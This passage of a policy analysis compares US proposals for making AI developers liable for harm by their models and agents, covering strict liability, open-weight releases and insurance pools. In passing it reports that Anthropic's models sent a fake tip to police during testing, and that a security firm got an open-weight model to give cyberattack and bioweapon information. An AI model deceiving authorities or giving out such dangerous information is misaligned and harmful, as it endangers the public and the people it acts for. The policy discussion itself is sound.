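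Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings blame chatbots for teenagers' deaths although no court had yet found a chatbot company liable. Reason (2025) suggests that two pending cases could clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. The lack of a ruling is a fair reason for caution about the findings. But companies can settle such cases before a court rules, which would leave the duty of care question unresolved.

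The approach has support in both parties. A summary from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, describes a 2026 draft with very similar rules for developers and deployers.

### Two proposals that drop fault

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc 2026), developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. On this point the draft goes much further than California's AB 316, which leaves the defence of reasonable care in place.

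The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. The institute campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies. Its bill would make developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophes, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
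- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

A single event or a year's accumulated harm can meet the numerical thresholds. The bill applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations and control general-purpose models capable of such harm. If several such developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others.

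Under the bill, anyone who suffered catastrophic harm could sue, alone or in a class action, and a state attorney general could seek penalties. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had been careful or that the model had acted autonomously, but it could argue that its model did not cause the harm or that its own contribution was too remote. Deployers and users would not be liable under it unless they belonged to the developer's corporate group, although other laws would still apply. Contracts that made customers reimburse a developer for its liability would be void.

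| Proposal | Who is liable | For what harm | What the claimant must show besides causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Hacking by AI agents | Knowing and reckless use, or a lack of reasonable safeguards |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Injury, property damage, financial and reputational loss, distress | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect |
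| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm done by their AI agents | Not a lack of reasonable care |
| ARCH Act | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophes | No fault or defect |

The ARCH Act would not change the outcome for Lopez or for a single pedestrian hit by a van. Even $500 million in losses from simultaneous data leaks at 50 payroll companies would fall below the bill's property threshold. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has a companion bill for smaller harms. That bill would treat the developer as a product manufacturer, and deployers could share liability according to their contribution.

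### After the November elections

None of the three federal proposals has become law. Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, but a day later LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to. Trahan's proposal was a discussion draft. Like the RISE Act, any bill still pending in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

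Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will control which bills get hearings. That should help Murphy and Trahan. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need another Democrat to lead it. President Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The ARCH Act has no force until a state enacts it, but it does not depend on Congress.

### The case for liability without fault

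Supporters of strict liability first argue that victims lack access to the evidence they need to prove negligence. "Victims can't prove what they can't see," according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The records that would show whether a developer trained and tested its model carefully are usually inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, tests and governance for outsiders to verify their claims or assign liability. Courts also judge care partly by industry standards, as Lawfare explains, and a handful of leading developers may largely set those standards.

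Strict liability is only one way to help victims of concealed negligence. Disclosure orders and presumptions of fault, like those in the European Commission's withdrawn proposal, would also help them, but without making careful companies pay.

Those measures do not answer the argument based on remaining risk, which is the harm an AI agent may cause even after its developer has taken all reasonable care. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that people tend to do too much of an activity when others bear the cost of such harm, as in the payroll example, and that strict liability would make AI laboratories pay for the risks they create.

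The security expert Bruce Schneier has made a similar argument about ordinary software for more than two decades. *Liability Changes Everything* (2003) argues that software companies underinvest in security because their customers bear the cost of breaches. Schneier would have vendors pay only part of the loss, since attackers and the owners of badly run networks also contribute to it. His argument supports moving some of the loss to developers, but does not by itself show that careful developers should pay.

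Supporters also point out that the law already applies strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care and is not in common use. Law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should extend strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI.

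Using an AI agent to chase debts or answer emails is becoming too common to pass that test, and rarely threatens physical harm. Training one of the largest models is a better candidate because few companies do it, but judges may still hesitate. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway sought to hold a chemical maker strictly liable for a toxic leak from a tank car. Judge Richard Posner refused, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to encourage that care. An AI developer would make the same argument about failures that better testing could catch. The ARCH Act would settle the matter by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous.

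In September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm gave the Senate a narrower proposal. According to LaCasse, Ohm would make developers and deployers strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries from cyber incidents involving AI. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family would not have to prove carelessness. Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue under the hacking law for other losses. Unlike the ARCH Act, his proposal would help a single victim and keep pressure on deployers.

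Legislators could also choose something less than full strict liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* considers giving AI agents their own legal duties, which would let respondeat superior apply to them. A court could then hold a principal liable when its agent breached a duty. The principal of an AI driver, for example, would still owe nothing for an accident that no careful driver could have avoided.

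### The case against

An obvious objection to removing the shields is that firms would pay for harm they could not have prevented. But respondeat superior already makes careful employers pay for such harm, and liability can still lead a firm to stop using an agent it cannot make safe.

Strict liability could also lead a company to withhold a useful system whose benefits go largely to other people. Suppose a general-purpose model drove every vehicle in the United States and cut road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 400. Those 400 deaths would still exceed the ARCH Act's threshold of 100, and the developer would have to pay even for accidents in which a careful human driver would owe nothing.

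The cost might be small, though. At $10 million a death, 400 deaths a year would cost $4 billion. Spread over the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, that is about an eighth of a cent a mile, which passengers would hardly notice. The objection is stronger for a free medical chatbot, whose users may benefit greatly but pay nothing towards its liability.

The ARCH Act's computing threshold exempts small firms. The AI LEAD Act has no such threshold, so a two-person company that adapts a model and sells it could face the same claims as OpenAI. Exempting that company would protect it but might leave the people it harms with no one else to sue.

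Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a further difficulty because their developers cannot monitor or recall the copies. Under the ARCH Act, a developer would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving its released model or models derived from it, which could stop some releases. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts these benefits. The British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, to give dangerous information on subjects including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

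A developer that expects its model to help with such attacks has good reason to keep it closed, and the bill would add a financial reason. The case is harder when a model's benefits are large and widely shared but its developer earns nothing from the copies, because strict liability could then discourage a release that would do more good than harm.

Republican senators at the September hearing worried mainly about China. Rick Scott said the United States had to remain competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind, according to Roll Call. Liability would raise American developers' costs. A Chinese company selling in the United States could face the same claims, but an American court might struggle to collect from it. The AI LEAD Act would make foreign developers appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits. Its rule on unreachable developers would also give American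 businesses a reason to avoid suppliers who could not pay, which could help American developers compete, at least in the domestic market.

### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration also wants developers to face liability, but opposes new rules to impose it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies on 9 October that they must disclose incidents and remedy the harm, but did not say what would happen if they refused. Leading companies have also signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

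A reasonable argument for relying on existing law is that courts can apply negligence to a technology legislators did not foresee, and adjust as they learn more. Ohm praised the common law for this flexibility at the hearing, although he also asked Congress for strict liability.

Bessent's principle seems to go further than the law he relies on, under which a careful creator often owes nothing. American courts have not settled how far product liability covers AI. The Institute for Law & AI has warned senators that courts decide only the cases before them and may respond slowly. Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, for instance, remains undecided after nearly four years.

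Weil told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A person who knowingly does this generally commits a crime, but a model is not a person, and its developer may not have known what the model was doing.

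The warning is most accurate for crimes that require intent. In a civil case, the victim might still show that the company supervised its agent carelessly. But if the company was careful and the product had no provable defect, Weil's description could fit a civil claim too. The Hawley–Murphy bill would close part of the criminal gap, but it would not help the victim in such a civil case, because a careful developer would also escape liability under the bill.

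### Can insurance support removal?

Strict liability works poorly if defendants cannot pay, and insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI claims. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, reports that W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion in several kinds of business policy for claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. AIG and Great American also moved to exclude AI. Munich Re, Beazley and Chubb sell specialised cover, but Afroze describes the market as fragmented, expensive and out of reach for many organisations.

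Insurers have little past data for setting prices, and it quickly goes out of date. They also struggle to judge how safe a customer's AI is. If they charge everyone the same premium, the most careless companies have the most reason to buy, and careful ones may drop out.

Afroze proposes making companies insure one another, as shipowners have done through mutual clubs since 1855. Membership would be compulsory for developers and deployers above a certain scale, such as employers that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim directly from the shared insurance pool without proving fault. The pool would then recover money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the harm.

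Compulsory membership in the pool would keep careful companies from leaving, but it would not by itself make companies careful. Suppose 50 payroll companies share all losses equally. A company that stops monitoring its AI agent saves $200,000 and adds $300,000 to the pool's expected claims, but pays only $6,000 of that increase. To discourage this, the pool would have to inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Shipowners' clubs do this and can refuse cover to members that neglect safety, though AI models are harder to inspect than ships.

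Very large losses are even harder to insure. The clubs share claims above $10 million, buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion, and can call on members for a total of about $9 billion. Afroze proposes similar layers for AI, but thousands of AI agents may share one fault, whereas ships seldom all sink for the same reason. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

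Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the ARCH Act requires developers to carry insurance, so victims of a very large loss might still recover no more than the liable companies' assets.

The nuclear industry is one example of how to combine strict liability with insurance. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, an American power reactor must have about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. But the operators' liability is still capped at that total.

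Weil proposes that courts charge developers for potential catastrophes before they happen, by awarding punitive damages when smaller accidents reveal the same danger. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and a 0.01% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe that its developer could not pay for. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

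The calculation requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. American law generally allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should seldom reach ten times the compensation, which they would under this proposal. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. But some states forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, and an insurer that now refuses to cover a chatbot's mistakes is unlikely to cover punitive damages where it may.
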